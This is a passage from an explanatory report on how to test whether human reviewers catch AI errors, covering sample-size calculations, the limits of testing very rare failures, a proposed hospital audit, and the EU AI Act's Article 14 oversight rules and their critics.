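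| Miss rate | Margin | AI errors needed | Cases if the AI is wrong on 2% | Cases if the AI is wrong on 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±5 points | 385 | 19,250 | 77,000 |
| 20% | ±5 points | 246 | 12,300 | 49,200 |
| 10% | ±5 points | 139 | 6,950 | 27,800 |
| 50% | ±10 points | 97 | 4,850 | 19,400 |

The test takes longer with a better AI because there are fewer errors to collect. An organisation that handles 1,000 cases a week would need about 19 weeks to collect 385 errors at a 2% error rate, and the supplier might replace the model before then. A rougher estimate is often enough. About 100 errors will distinguish a reviewer who misses 10% of them from one who misses 60%.

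### Failures too rare to test for

Some organisations want to show that the AI and the reviewer together almost never let an error through. Suppose the target is no more than one uncaught error in 1,000 cases. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of seeing no uncaught errors in n cases would be 0.999ⁿ. For 99% confidence that the rate is no higher, this chance must be 1% or less:

n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,600

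The organisation therefore needs about 4,600 cases in a row without an uncaught error, or about 6,600 cases if it allows one uncaught error. The test is also hard to pass, because a pair that lets through only one error in 10,000 cases, ten times better than the target, still has a 37% chance of at least one uncaught error in 4,600.

Halving the target failure rate doubles the number of cases needed. Showing a failure rate of no more than one in a million requires 4.6 million cases without a failure. A reviewer who judged 200 cases a day would need 63 years to get through them.

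Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through this problem at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met it would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one copy to fail would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

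Engineers could avoid such long tests if separately written programs failed independently. Butler and Finelli give an example with three programs that vote once a second and each fail on one run in a million. If the programs fail independently, the chance that the vote fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

Testing can't establish the assumption either. In another of their examples, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours, so independent programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, 1,000 times as often, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of producing no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the programs were independent.

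Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can therefore show that programs with observable failure rates don't fail independently, but not that extremely reliable programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli add that a formula allowing for some dependence would have the same problem, because nobody could check it at such low failure rates.

They found one exception, a system that acts rarely but is quick to test. If it acted once a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to 16 days. Two AI models that check each other might come close to this if a computer could mark their answers, but a human reviewer who needs several minutes per case could not.

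Less extreme claims are easier to support. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require this, and an organisation that does only what a standard requires may miss a chance to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that anyone assessing software can scientifically justify only fairly modest levels of reliability. One uncaught error in 1,000 cases is modest in this sense, and many organisations would find it useful to know that they had achieved it.

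### An audit for hospitals

Amoei and colleagues propose an audit of this kind for hospitals that plan to use a language model. Doctors record a diagnosis and plan before they see the model's answer, and the hospital sorts the cases by whether the doctor, the model, both or neither was wrong. It then repeats the audit with doctors using the model.

The hospital sets its limits in advance, with a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm. Once the model is in use, a disagreement goes to a second doctor who judges the case independently. The hospital keeps checking samples of cases. Named people can pause the model and must order a new audit after any major update.

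Amoei and colleagues illustrate the audit with 1,000 invented cases. Only the doctor is wrong on 80, only the model is wrong on 60, and both are wrong on 15. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about seven cases, so the coincident-failure ratio is 2.1. They suggest that a hospital might reject a model if the ratio is above 1.2.

That limit could lead a hospital to reject a useful arrangement. In the example, the doctors caught 60 of the model's 75 errors, so their conditional miss rate was 20%, with a 95% range of about 13% to 30%. Doctors who erred independently of the model on 40% of cases would meet the limit but miss twice as many of its errors. A limit on the conditional miss rate would be a more direct test of the protection.

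The proposed limit is also very hard to meet in a small audit. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a doctor and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. The pair passes only if the whole margin of error is below the limit. In 1,000 cases, that allows at most two shared errors, even though independent errors would be expected to overlap in seven.

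Serious harm is even harder to assess. If serious harm is at stake in 1% of cases, an audit of 1,000 contains about ten such cases, which Amoei and colleagues call a minimum for detecting a problem. A model that was wrong on 7.5% of those ten would make less than one error on average, so the audit would provide almost no evidence of whether doctors catch its most dangerous mistakes.

Nobody has yet tried the audit framework in live use. It works only where a hospital can establish the right diagnosis. Amoei and colleagues expect repeat audits to be hardest where suppliers update their models often.

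### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. Its main provision on human review, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers systems that the law classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that supply such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

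- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But the rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, and these are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

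Either of the two people can stop a false match by refusing to confirm it, but the rule gives no protection against matches that the system misses. Both people start from a match that the system has proposed, so it may influence both of them. Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both to come from the same organisation and one to be the system's operator. Article 14 requires them to verify the match "separately" but doesn't explicitly forbid the second person from knowing the first one's verdict. In the children's hospital described earlier, one nurse usually gave the other information that could influence the check.

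Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these dates:

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

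Systems already in use before these dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards. The law will presume that a provider who follows these standards has met the requirements they cover.

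### Whether the law asks for evidence

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm. None of the policies required anyone to test how well people worked with an algorithm before an agency began to use it. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before adopting an algorithm.

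Much of this criticism applies to Article 14. It requires effective oversight but doesn't set a maximum miss rate or require anyone to measure the miss rate. Making overseers aware of automation bias is a weak substitute, since the students whom Skitka taught about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures chosen in advance. A regulator could read this as covering the people who oversee the system, but the Act doesn't explicitly say so.

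People raised the problem before the law was final. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, cited the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The driver had the authority to intervene but no time to do so, because the car gave its alert 0.2 seconds before the collision. A test with real drivers could have revealed this. Article 14 names automation bias, so a forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes too far in complaining that the article doesn't acknowledge such problems. But the article doesn't say what level of automation bias would make oversight ineffective.

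Green's first claim is too strong if it means that people can't catch an AI's errors at all. The City University readers who worked without the software's output caught 57% of the cancers it had missed. The claim is more convincing for people who approve a long series of requests, like Anthropic's testers.

The Act also partly addresses the worry that oversight makes faulty systems acceptable. Article 14 treats oversight as a safeguard particularly for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider can't use a human reviewer to excuse a system that fails them. This protection depends on regulators enforcing those requirements.

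Other writers accept that overseers are unreliable but want to keep them. Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes institutions designed on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, much as democracies limit the power of officials. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* calls oversight a necessary safeguard but argues that the Act makes doubtful assumptions about human judgement and what overseers can know. Both positions are compatible with Green's demand for evidence.

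A more practical objection to that demand is that a single clinic may see too few AI errors to estimate its miss rate precisely. A clinic with 2,000 cases a year and an AI that is wrong on 2% of them would collect only 40 errors a year, enough to estimate a miss rate near 50% to within about 15 percentage points. A provider could combine results from many clinics, while each clinic used planted errors to test its own staff. Article 14 already divides oversight measures between the provider and the organisation using the system, so it allows for this arrangement.

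The technical standards and the guidelines that the European Commission must issue on applying Articles 8 to 15 may determine whether anyone has to do this. They could require a measured miss rate as proof of effective oversight, or accept training records and a working stop button.
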